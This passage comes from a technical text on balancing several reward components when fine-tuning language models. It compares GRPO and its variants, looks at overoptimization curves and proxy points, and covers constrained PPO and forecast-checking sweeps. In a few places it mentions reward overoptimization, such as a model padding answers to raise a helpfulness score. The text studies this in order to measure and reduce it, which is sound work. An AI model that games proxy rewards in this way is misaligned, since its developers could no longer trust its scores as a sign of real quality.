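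| Length weight | Overlong, GRPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Overlong, GDPO | Accuracy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 54.7% |

Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 raised the share of overlong answers by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and the share was lower at 0.5 than at 0.75 under both algorithms. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95 percent of answers stayed within the length limit.

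The small differences may be due to chance. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so with 16 answers to each, 0.2 points is one answer out of 480, and Liu and colleagues report only one result per weight. It is safer to conclude that halving the weight barely affected length. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose with each cut in the weight, by 3.1 points in total, but average accuracy over five benchmarks rose only from 68.3 to 68.8 percent.

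Liu and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the gap in difficulty between the rewards, which a change in weight has to be large enough to overcome. The timing suggests a possible mechanism. Suppose the length reward reaches its maximum in 100 steps at a weight of 1, and the time needed is inversely proportional to the weight. It would then take 200 steps at a weight of 0.5 and 400 at 0.25, so all three runs would reach the maximum before step 500. Lowering the weight would make the responses shorten more slowly without changing their final length.

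GRPO further weakens the effect of the length weight on problems where all 16 answers are wrong, because their rewards differ only because of length, so the weight cancels.

In a separate experiment, modest changes in weight also had little effect on length, less than changes in the training settings did. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With conciseness weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.375, the best checkpoints averaged 701, 687 and 650 tokens. When they changed the learning-rate schedule and some other training settings, the same weights gave 831, 861 and 842 tokens.

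### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues then made the length reward conditional on correctness:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is correct and has at most 4,000 tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier mathematics example with four answers, per-component normalization with equal weights and the plain length reward gives the long correct answer and the short wrong one the same advantage, zero. With the conditional reward, only the short correct answer scores for length, so the long correct answer gets +0.42, the short correct one +2.73 and each wrong one −1.58. Raising the length weight can no longer put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one.

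The AIME results with the conditional reward were as follows.

| Length weight | Overlong, GRPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Overlong, GDPO | Accuracy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 53.3% | 12.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.75 | 38.3% | 55.5% | 31.9% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 56.5% | 32.1% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 51.2% | 56.8% | 32.8% | 57.7% |

At a weight of 1, the change raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model's 55.4. Overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, probably because the model no longer gains anything by keeping a wrong answer short, and it gets many AIME problems wrong. During training, correctness dipped only slightly before recovering.

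Each cut in the weight now increased the share of overlong answers, so a forecaster could have predicted the direction. The size of the increase was still hard to predict. Under GDPO, the first cut added 19.6 percentage points and the next two together added 0.9. The direction was also less consistent on AMC, an easier competition, where GDPO's overlong share went from 3.8 to 10.3, then 9.3, then 11.2 percent.

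A conditional reward works only if the model sometimes meets the condition. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of reasoning in Japanese, describes a reward that required both the right format and a correct answer. The untrained model would never have earned this reward, so it would have learned nothing from it. The researchers therefore started with a looser reward that gave separate credit for format, for reasoning in Japanese and for the answer, and switched to the strict one later.

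Shang and colleagues show, however, that partial credit can slow training when the starting model produces partly correct responses much more often than fully correct ones, because probability shifts to the partly correct ones. A developer can estimate from saved samples whether partial credit is necessary. If 1 percent of responses meet the full condition, only 15 percent of groups of 16 contain one that does, so a strict reward would provide little signal. If 20 percent of responses meet it, 97 percent of groups contain one, and the model can probably learn without partial credit.

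### A component close to its maximum

A reward that the model has nearly mastered can still strongly influence training. Suppose 15 of 16 responses pass a format check. The mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so per-component normalization gives each passing response +0.26 and the one failure about −3.9.

Now suppose that half of the responses are correct, including the one with the wrong format. With equal weights, the badly formatted correct answer has a total advantage of 1 − 3.87 = −2.87, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. Training would push the badly formatted correct answer down almost four times as hard as each wrong one. GRPO instead sums the rewards before normalizing, so both kinds of response have a total reward of 1 and an advantage of −0.88.

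Whether the stronger penalty is a mistake depends on the task. If a program has to read the output, a single format error can make a correct answer useless. But if the format is only a convenience, the model loses credit for a correct answer because of a minor fault.

As the model masters a component and its pass rate climbs from 50 to 94 percent, the component's influence falls by about half under GRPO, but under per-component normalization it falls only when every response in a group gets the same score on that component. If each response independently has a 94 percent chance of passing, about 64 percent of groups of 16 still contain a failure. If the chance is 99 percent, 15 percent of groups do.

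### Reweighting by remaining headroom

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* proposes a method called SA-MRPO that lowers a component's weight as its average score nears the maximum. It first measures saturation over the whole batch,

$$s_k = \frac{\text{average score} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

and then replaces the nominal weight with

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

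where the exponent γ sets how strongly saturation counts. The rest of the method is the same as GDPO, which corresponds to γ = 0.

The adjustment can reverse the sign of a response's advantage. Suppose a response is well formatted but wrong, and its weighted format advantage is χ times as large as its weighted correctness disadvantage, with χ above 1. GDPO gives it a positive advantage. Under SA-MRPO, the two parts cancel when $\chi\,(1-s_1)^\gamma = (1-s_2)^\gamma$, where component 1 is format and component 2 is correctness. Taking logarithms gives the threshold

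$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln\big((1-s_2)/(1-s_1)\big)}$$

If format is 95 percent saturated, correctness is 40 percent saturated and χ is 2, the threshold for γ is ln 2 / ln(0.60/0.05), or about 0.28. Training therefore favors the response at γ = 0.25 and discourages it at γ = 0.75. By the same formula, the advantage of the correct answer that failed the format check turns from negative to positive at γ = ln 3.87 / ln 8, or about 0.65, if the whole batch has the same pass rates as the answer's group. A developer can compute these reversals from a saved table of scores before training.

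In the best-replicated experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on correctness and length, with three runs per setting. The length reward was 1 up to 1,024 tokens and fell to 0 at 2,048. The table gives average scores on held-out problems, including those for SAW and DVAO, two other methods of adjusting weights.

| Method | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
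| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 |
| DVAO | 0.452 | 0.996 |

Correctness rose and the length reward fell with every increase in γ, so the effect of changing γ was more predictable here than that of changing the length weight in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

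On four mathematics benchmarks, SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9 percent accuracy over two training runs, compared with 47.4 for SAW and 42.6 for GDPO over three runs each. The standard deviations were about 2 points, so the lead over GDPO is well outside the variation between runs, but the lead over SAW is not. GDPO's training lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 47.8 percent, though the untrained model's responses were more than twice as long.

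The paper's broadest claim has less support. SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, by at most 5 points, but the comparisons came from only three pairs of models, with each model trained once. SA-MRPO also had a higher rate of overlong responses than GDPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though its rate never exceeded 1.7 percent. In another set of single runs, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy peaked at γ = 0.5 instead of continuing to rise with γ.

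SA-MRPO's weights also depend on the maximum that the developer declares, which the model may be unable to reach. For example, if a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 0.9 for correctness, and the rule would still count the remaining 0.1 as room for improvement.

### Other ways of moving the weights

SAW weights each reward component in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean over the batch. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$, this coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or 0.26 at a pass rate of 94 percent, 1 at 50 percent and 3.9 at 6 percent. SAW therefore shifts weight toward components the model rarely gets right. In tool calling, it made the format reward rise sooner once correctness had leveled off, although final accuracy rose by at most about 1 point.

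The benefit of SAW may also depend on the model. When Zhai and colleagues added SAW to GDPO for training models to write database queries, average accuracy fell from 67.3 to 65.9 percent with a 3-billion-parameter model and rose from 71.6 to 72.2 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. The drop is about one standard deviation between random seeds for the smaller model, and the gain is about two for the larger model, so the gain is less likely to be due to chance.

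DVAO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, changes less than its description suggests. It multiplies each normalized component by its share of the total effective weight. The component's standard deviation then appears once above and once below the line, and cancels:

$$\sum_k \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\cdot\frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\sigma_k} = \frac{R - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

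DVAO changes only the denominator of the centered weighted sum, so within a group it ranks responses exactly as GRPO does and gives the same ones positive advantages. The only difference is that its updates are smaller when components conflict. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 and a correlation of −0.5, DVAO divides by 6 and GRPO by 4.58.

The published comparisons of DVAO and GDPO disagree. In Jiang and colleagues' test on mathematics with a 4,000-token limit, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 42.2 percent accuracy with DVAO and 13.4 percent with GDPO, below the untrained model's 25.8. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, GDPO scored higher on the benchmarks, 42.6 percent to 40.0. Jiang and colleagues also tried per-component normalization without GDPO's batch-wide step and got 38.8 percent. Since that step rescales every advantage in a batch alike,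 the 13.4 percent result looks more like an unstable run than a consequence of the reward balance. Instability may also explain their report that GDPO's trade-off "fluctuates incoherently" across five accuracy weights from 0.1 to 0.9.

Lu and colleagues propose two further schemes. One multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front. The factor is the same for every response in a step, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel it. Under GRPO, the scheme changed accuracy by −0.7 to +1.8 points, and much of that change may be due to chance.

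The other scheme compares gradients, which give the direction each reward would move the model's parameters. It raises a component's weight when its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. The weights started equal, but the conciseness weight quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. A forecaster who saw only that fall would have predicted longer responses, but the responses on the Pareto front averaged 650 tokens, compared with 831 to 861 for models with fixed weights. The method is also much slower, because it needs a separate gradient for each reward. *SAW* reports that training steps took 159 to 189 percent longer with two rewards, compared with less than 3 percent longer for SAW's own weights.

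### Forecasting a run whose weights move

Adaptive weights make some forecasts easier. A rule such as SA-MRPO's specifies in advance how a component will lose influence, whereas under GRPO this depends on how the spread of its scores shrinks. A developer can apply the rule to the average scores from an earlier run to estimate which component will dominate at each stage.

The rule makes the effect of a nominal weight harder to predict because it partly offsets any change to that weight. In the runs with γ = 0.75, the length reward averaged 0.923, leaving headroom of 0.077. Doubling the nominal length weight doubles the adjusted weight at first, and responses get shorter. The adjusted weight returns to its original value once the headroom has shrunk by a factor of $2^{1/0.75}$, or about 2.5. This happens when the average length reward reaches 0.969, a rise of less than 0.05. Doubling the weight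 should therefore have only a small effect on length, but nobody has tested this prediction, because the published experiments varied γ and not the nominal weights.

Errors in the scorer can also change the effective weights. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* tested this by setting a random 30 percent of length rewards to zero while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Correctness fell by 10.2 points under DVAO, roughly the model's entire gain from training. It fell by 5.9 points under GDPO, 2.3 under SAW, and 2.1 to 2.7 under SA-MRPO. With 10 percent of the rewards set to zero, no method lost more than 0.4 points. Each result comes from a single run, but the large loss under DVAO fits the algebra, since random zeros widen the spread of the length reward and so increase its effective weight.

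For a run with fixed weights, the reward curves from an earlier run are the most useful evidence. If a component reached its maximum long before the end of training, a moderate cut in its weight will probably delay its rise but barely change the final behavior. If it was still rising when training stopped, the same cut is more likely to affect the final behavior. With adaptive weights, the developer also needs a log of the adjusted weights at each step, because the configuration file contains only the nominal weights.

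## Finding where more of a component stops helping

The methods described so far predict scores and other measurable behaviors, but responses can get worse even when all the predictions are correct. For example, a model might reach the predicted helpfulness score by padding its answers. Before raising a component's weight, a developer therefore also needs to know the component's proxy point, which is the value of the component at which further increases begin to lower true quality.

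### Overoptimization curves for a single reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and then falls as training pushes up one learned reward. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 models against these small proxies and tracked the score that the large reward model gave their responses, called the gold score.

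They wrote the gain in gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, the curves are

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - c\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - c\,d)$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted to each reward model. Setting the slope of the first curve to zero puts its peak at $d = e^{a/c - 1}$. If $a$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20. If $c$ is really 0.36, the peak is at 35, so a small error in the fit moves the peak a long way. The error costs little, though, because the curve is flat near the top. Stopping at 35 when the peak is at 20 loses only 5 percent of the gain. Going much further is expensive, and by a divergence of 148 the whole gain is gone.

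Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $c$, so quality held up for longer. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

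Later work has found the same pattern with other models, but the fall after the peak varies. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters. With a KL penalty of 0.005, the gold score leveled off and stayed there, and by the end of training 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold score. With a weaker penalty of 0.001, the gold score declined slightly. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that a penalty acts like early stopping.

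*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a steeper fall, with a reward from a language model that reasons before it judges. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the judge it was trained with rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. A policy trained with an untuned version of the same judge had a lower peak gold rating, 542, but a higher gold rating at step 460, so which judge was better depended on when training stopped.

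Fresh preference labels reduce overoptimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new preferences on the latest policy's responses and retrained the reward model. At high divergence, the gold score collapsed in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

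A reward model's benchmark score is a poor substitute for measuring any of this. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained with the reward models.

### Forecasting quality from samples

If someone can score saved responses for true quality, the covariance formula also predicts whether a small increase in a component's weight will improve or worsen responses. For ideal policies trained on one reward, the covariance between quality and that reward reaches zero at the proxy point. A developer can recompute this covariance at each checkpoint to see how fast it is shrinking.

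Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested forecasts of this kind. They edited a reward model in eight ways to place more or less value on headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. After fixing every forecast, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from six starting points, in 54 runs including controls. They set aside two edits that sent response length out of control. For the other six, the covariances correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes in these features whose forecast had the same sign at every starting point.

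Quality was harder to predict. Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts ranked the edits almost correctly by their effect on the gold score, with a rank correlation of 0.89. By step 200, the ranking had reversed. When the researchers recomputed the covariances at a later checkpoint, some had grown and others had changed sign. The predicted order did hold for three real upgrades of the reward model, so forecasts don't always fail this quickly. But a covariance measured before training gives only the slope at the starting point, so a developer who wants to find the peak needs measurements from later in training.

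### Proxy points for two rewards

A composite reward complicates the search because raising one component usually changes the others. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied a case with two components in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line after a snippet of everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset. One component was METEOR, which measures how well the reply's words match those of the real next line, allowing for synonyms. The other was 1 if a classifier found the same intent in both lines, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

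Six other text metrics stood in for human judgment. Three measured overlap with the real line, and three measured the variety and length of the replies. Moskovitz and colleagues chose them so that pushing either reward too far would lower the result, and they state that they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests methods for handling overoptimization but doesn't measure how common the problem is.

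They first looked for each proxy point separately. They trained five policies on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, with different random seeds and no KL penalty, and plotted quality against the reward. Quality rose and then fell in both cases, and they took the reward at the peak as the proxy point.

Next, the researchers pooled the measurements from all ten runs. Each measurement included a METEOR score, an intent score and a quality score, so they could fit a surface that predicts quality from the two rewards. Predicted quality peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the two separate proxy points.

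No run reached that combination. The surface was a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients, and the runs provided data only along their own paths. To avoid showing false peaks, the researchers hid the regions with too little data, but they describe this step as a heuristic.

### Whether correlation moves the points

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between the rewards significantly affects where the proxy points lie. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it used one pair of rewards and never varied the correlation. The gap between the joint optimum and the separate points could also have another cause.

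Suppose quality depends only on the average scores $x$ and $y$ of two components, in one of two ways:

$$Q_1 = 2x - x^2 + 2y - y^2$$

$$Q_2 = 3x + 3y - x^2 - y^2 - xy$$

Both are highest when $x$ and $y$ are 1. The last term in $Q_2$ makes each component less useful when the other is already high. This could happen if both rewards favor longer answers, for example. The table shows the proxy point that a developer would find for $x$ by training on the first component alone.

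| Quality | Proxy point for x if y stays at 0 | Proxy point for x if y rises half as fast | Value of x at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$ | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| $Q_2$ | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.00 |

With $Q_1$, the separate proxy point is wrong only when training on one component also raises the other, but with $Q_2$ it is wrong even when the second component doesn't move. The gap can therefore come from correlation between the components or from the way quality depends on the two scores together. Correlation changes the separate points but not the joint optimum, because it affects which combinations of scores a run passes through, not how good each combination is.

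To find out what happened in the dialogue experiment, researchers would have to repeat it with pairs of rewards that are more and less correlated. Whatever the explanation, quality was higher when Moskovitz and colleagues used the joint optimum as a target for further training than when they used the separately found points.

### Setting targets instead of weights

A developer who knows the right scores still has to find weights that produce them. Moskovitz and colleagues leave that to the training process. Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while holding each component's average $m_i(\pi)$ at its target $t_i$:

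$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i(\pi) = t_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, written $\mu_i$, and to look for a balance point of

$$\max_\pi\,\min_\mu\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\big(m_i(\pi) - t_i\big)$$

Training alternates between two updates. It improves the policy using the current multipliers as reward weights, and then it adjusts each multiplier:

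$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \eta\,\big(t_i - m_i(\pi)\big)$$

where η is a step size. A component below its target gains weight, and one above its target loses weight. The multiplier can become negative, in which case training pushes the score back down. The adaptive methods described earlier, such as SA-MRPO, also change the weights during training, but they have no target at which a component should stop.

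While the multipliers stay fixed, this is the familiar objective with $\mu_i$ in place of $w_i/\beta$. In the earlier example of four answers to a math problem, suppose the developer wants 88.1 percent of answers to be right and 73.1 percent to be short. The multipliers then settle at 2 for correctness and 1 for brevity. This is equivalent to using weights of 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.5, which the developer didn't have to guess.

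Many developers already use a learned multiplier, the KL coefficient, without calling it that. A common version of PPO raises this coefficient when the policy has moved further than a chosen limit and lowers it otherwise. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies a learned multiplier to the harmfulness score from a separate model.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared six ways of using the two rewards.

| Method | What training does |
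|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | Maximizes the weighted sum |
| PPO | Maximizes the weighted sum while limiting the KL divergence |
| PPO-SAT | Penalizes the squared distance from each target, with fixed weights |
| μ-PPO | Minimizes the KL divergence while keeping each reward at or above its target |
| All-PPO | Maximizes the weighted sum while keeping each reward at or below its target |
| ξ-PPO | Minimizes the KL divergence while keeping each reward equal to its target |

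μ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced the highest quality over five random seeds, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was reasonably fair, because PPO and PPO-SAT used the best weights from ten trial runs each, and finding the proxy points had also taken ten runs.

The reward curves help explain the order. ξ-PPO brought both rewards close to their targets. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its target because the method sets only a lower limit, and this may have reduced the quality of its output somewhat. All-PPO stayed below both targets as intended but did worse than the other two. In an example run, its multipliers and rewards swung widely. Its objective both rewards and forbids an increase in each component, and Moskovitz and colleagues consider such conflicts a common source of instability.

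### Wrong targets and longer runs

Moskovitz and colleagues repeated ξ-PPO with both targets 10 percent lower, and again with both 10 percent higher. The low targets, about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent, sped up early progress because the policy reached them soon and could then move back toward the reference model, but quality leveled off at a lower level than with the original targets. With the high targets, about 0.25 and 0.53, training ignored the KL divergence and pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful.

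Setting targets too high is risky because it can remove the penalty that holds the policy near the reference model. To keep training stable, ξ-PPO limits both multipliers to between −1 and 1 and weights the KL term by 2 minus their sum. If the policy can't reach its targets, both multipliers rise to 1 and the KL term's weight falls to zero. A developer who is unsure of a target is therefore safer choosing a low one, and can treat a multiplier that stays at its limit as a warning that the target is out of reach.

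In another test, the researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO for 384,000 steps, though they had tuned both methods for runs of 128,000. Across three seeds, quality was more stable under ξ-PPO than under PPO with fixed weights.

Fixed weights can fail in a longer run because they determine how fast each component rises, not where it stops. Suppose one component rises in proportion to its weight times the number of steps, and a second in proportion to its weight times the square root of the number of steps. If equal weights bring both to their proxy points at step 100, then by step 400 the first is at four times its proxy point and the second is at twice its own. For both to reach their proxy points at step 400 instead, the first weight would have to be a quarter as large and the second half as large. This changes the ratio of the weights, so no single ratio is right for both run lengths. Weights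 tuned on a short run are therefore a poor choice for a long final run, unless the KL penalty is strong enough for training to settle before the end.

### Later tests of constrained training

No one seems to have published a repeat of the two-reward experiment on a larger language model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, where they used ξ-PPO with one reward as a baseline for their own method. They trained Alpaca-7B on learned reward models of three sizes and used an 8-billion-parameter model for the gold score. They found the proxy point in several runs of ordinary PPO and used the most cautious value as the target.

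ξ-PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold score went on changing. Response length also varied unpredictably, and Dai and colleagues blame the instability of learned multipliers. They had changed how the method limits the multipliers, because the original version reacted too slowly in their short runs, so some of the instability may come from their own version.

The drift in the gold score is a more basic problem for proxy points. Fitting a surface to two rewards assumes that quality depends only on those rewards. If quality can change while the reward stays at its target, the assumption is false, and a proxy point found in one run may not be the right target for another run that reaches it by a different route. With METEOR and intent, the assumption was close enough to true for the targets to help. It may hold less well for learned reward models because they leave a policy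 more ways to earn the same score.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts constrained training to GRPO. The developer sets a limit on how often the policy may break each rule, and training learns the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues show that normalization matters here too. If the code adds the rewards and penalties before normalizing, a multiplier loses influence as violations become rare, because the constraint it weights then varies less. Normalizing each component first avoids this in every group where the constraint varies.

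Girgis and colleagues also warn that raising one multiplier changes the shared denominator, and so the influence of every other component. But as with CorrGRPO, a new denominator changes only how much each prompt counts, not the balance of components within a group. The researchers tested their method in a small grid with lava to avoid, on a driving benchmark and on mathematical reasoning. In all three, normalizing each component first improved compliance with the limits without reducing task performance.

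The standard theoretical guarantee for learned multipliers covers only the average over all the policies produced during training, so the final policy may still be oscillating around the target when training stops. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to guarantee that the final policy converges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above its limit. This removes one source of oscillation, but the developer again has to choose the size of the penalty in advance.

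### Access to true quality

All these methods need some measure of true quality to set the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest pausing training now and then so that people can rate the current policy's responses. Rating a few hundred responses per pause may be affordable, but the ten runs they needed to fit the surface would be too expensive for most large models.

They therefore also tried to find the targets within a single run, using the gradient-free Nelder–Mead method. The search keeps three pairs of targets, trains toward each pair with ξ-PPO and measures quality when the model reaches it. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats. The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one, and still achieved strong results. Some searches found the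 best point on the fitted surface, and others stopped at a lower peak. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that only a small range of target pairs was attainable, so even the starting guesses had a fair chance of being good.

More components would make both approaches harder. A polynomial of degree 10 has 66 coefficients for two rewards but 19,448 for seven, and the coding reward of Hu and colleagues has seven components. A quadratic surface in seven rewards has only 36 coefficients, which is more realistic to fit with the data from a few runs, but it can describe only one simple peak. A developer could also set targets for the two or three components that are easiest to exploit and keep ordinary weights on the rest. An exact check, such as whether a program passes its tests, may not need a target if passing is what the developer wants.

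Counting unfamiliar tokens in a model's responses can show, without human ratings, that a learned reward is becoming unreliable. Dai and colleagues trained their reward models both to score the training responses and to predict each next token in them, so a token to which such a model gives almost no probability is unlike anything in that data. In three PPO runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of comparisons when the responses contained no such tokens, and on 58 to 62 percent when they did. The number of these tokens rose sharply as overoptimization set in, so a developer can track it and ask for human ratings when it starts to climb.

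## Checking a forecast with small training runs

The methods described so far forecast the effects of a training run without carrying it out. A developer can then test the forecast by training a smaller model, or training for fewer steps, with the new reward weights and measuring what changes. Writing the forecast down first is important because almost any result can look expected afterward.

### Designing the sweep

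A sweep is a set of runs that differ in one setting. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to plan one. They did 1,668 runs on six small language models to compare ways of allocating a training budget. Before each study, they committed in writing to their hypotheses, main comparisons and the margin within which they would count two methods as equivalent.

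For a change in reward weights, the plan should list every behavior the developer can measure, including those that no component rewards. For each behavior, it should give an expected change, a range, and the developer's confidence that the result will fall within that range. It should also name the checkpoint to measure, since choosing the best-looking checkpoint later would bias the result.

A sweep needs to include at least the current weight, the planned weight and one in between. With only the first two, the developer can't tell whether an effect grows steadily, levels off or switches abruptly. A run beyond the planned weight is also useful because it shows how much further the weight can move before something breaks.

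Each weight needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance events such as the order of the prompts. Singh and colleagues used the same prompts and evaluation samples for all the methods they compared under one seed. Each seed then gives a paired difference, and luck that affects both runs cancels out. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s$, the number of seeds needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true shift of δ is roughly

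$$n \approx 7.85\,\Big(\frac{s}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

plus about two more when the number is small. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many seeds. In one of Singh and colleagues' studies, the paired differences in accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and 24 seeds gave an 86 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.8 points.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a developer plans to raise the brevity weight from 0.5 to 1. The developer writes down a forecast with 80 percent ranges, then trains a small model at weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with five seeds each. The figures in this example are invented, and changes are relative to the runs at 0.5.

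| Behavior | Forecast at 1 | Forecast range | Measured at 0.75 | Measured at 1 | 95 percent interval at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, tokens | −60 | −90 to −30 | −43 | −50 | −60 to −40 |
| Accuracy, points | −1 | −3 to +1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.2 |
| States its assumptions, points | −4 | −7 to −1 | −4 | −11 | −14.2 to −7.8 |

The accuracy row comes from five paired differences: −2.1, +0.6, −1.4, +1.1 and −0.7. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.34, so the standard error is 1.34/√5, or 0.60. With five seeds, a 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean, from −2.2 to +1.2. This interval includes zero, so the developer can't tell whether accuracy fell. By the formula, detecting a loss of 1 point would take about 16 seeds.

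The developer needs more than an inconclusive difference to claim that nothing changed. They have to show that any change lies within a margin set in advance, usually by checking that a 90 percent interval for the change fits inside it. Here that interval runs from −1.8 to +0.8 points, so the developer can claim that accuracy stayed within 2 points of its old value, but not within 1.

The length forecast was right. The forecast for stated assumptions had the right direction but was much too small. The result at the middle weight helps the developer decide, because at 0.75 the model already gets most of the shortening and loses only 4 points on stated assumptions.

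### Scoring the forecast

A forecast is useful only if it beats the guess that nothing will change. In the example, the length forecast was off by 10 tokens, while a guess of no change would have been off by 50. For accuracy, the forecast and the guess were both off by 0.5 points, so the forecast wasn't useful.

The ranges also need a score, or a forecaster could always be right by making them very wide. A standard score for an 80 percent range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. The range for stated assumptions was 6 points wide and missed by 4, so it scores 46. A range from −15 to −1 would have scored 14, and one from −40 to +40 would have scored 80.

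Singh and colleagues' results show why a forecast should be compared with a prediction of no change. Their rule predicts when choosing medium-difficulty prompts will improve training, and five of its six preregistered predictions were correct. But four of those five were predictions of no gain, which was the more common outcome. The researchers therefore give most weight to two tests in which they aimed the method at harder prompts and the gain disappeared, as predicted.

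Measuring many behaviors also produces false alarms. If a developer measures 20 behaviors and none has changed, on average one will still cross the usual 5 percent threshold. Singh and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which requires the smallest of $m$ p-values to be below 0.05/$m$, the next below 0.05/($m$−1), and so on.

### What past sweeps found

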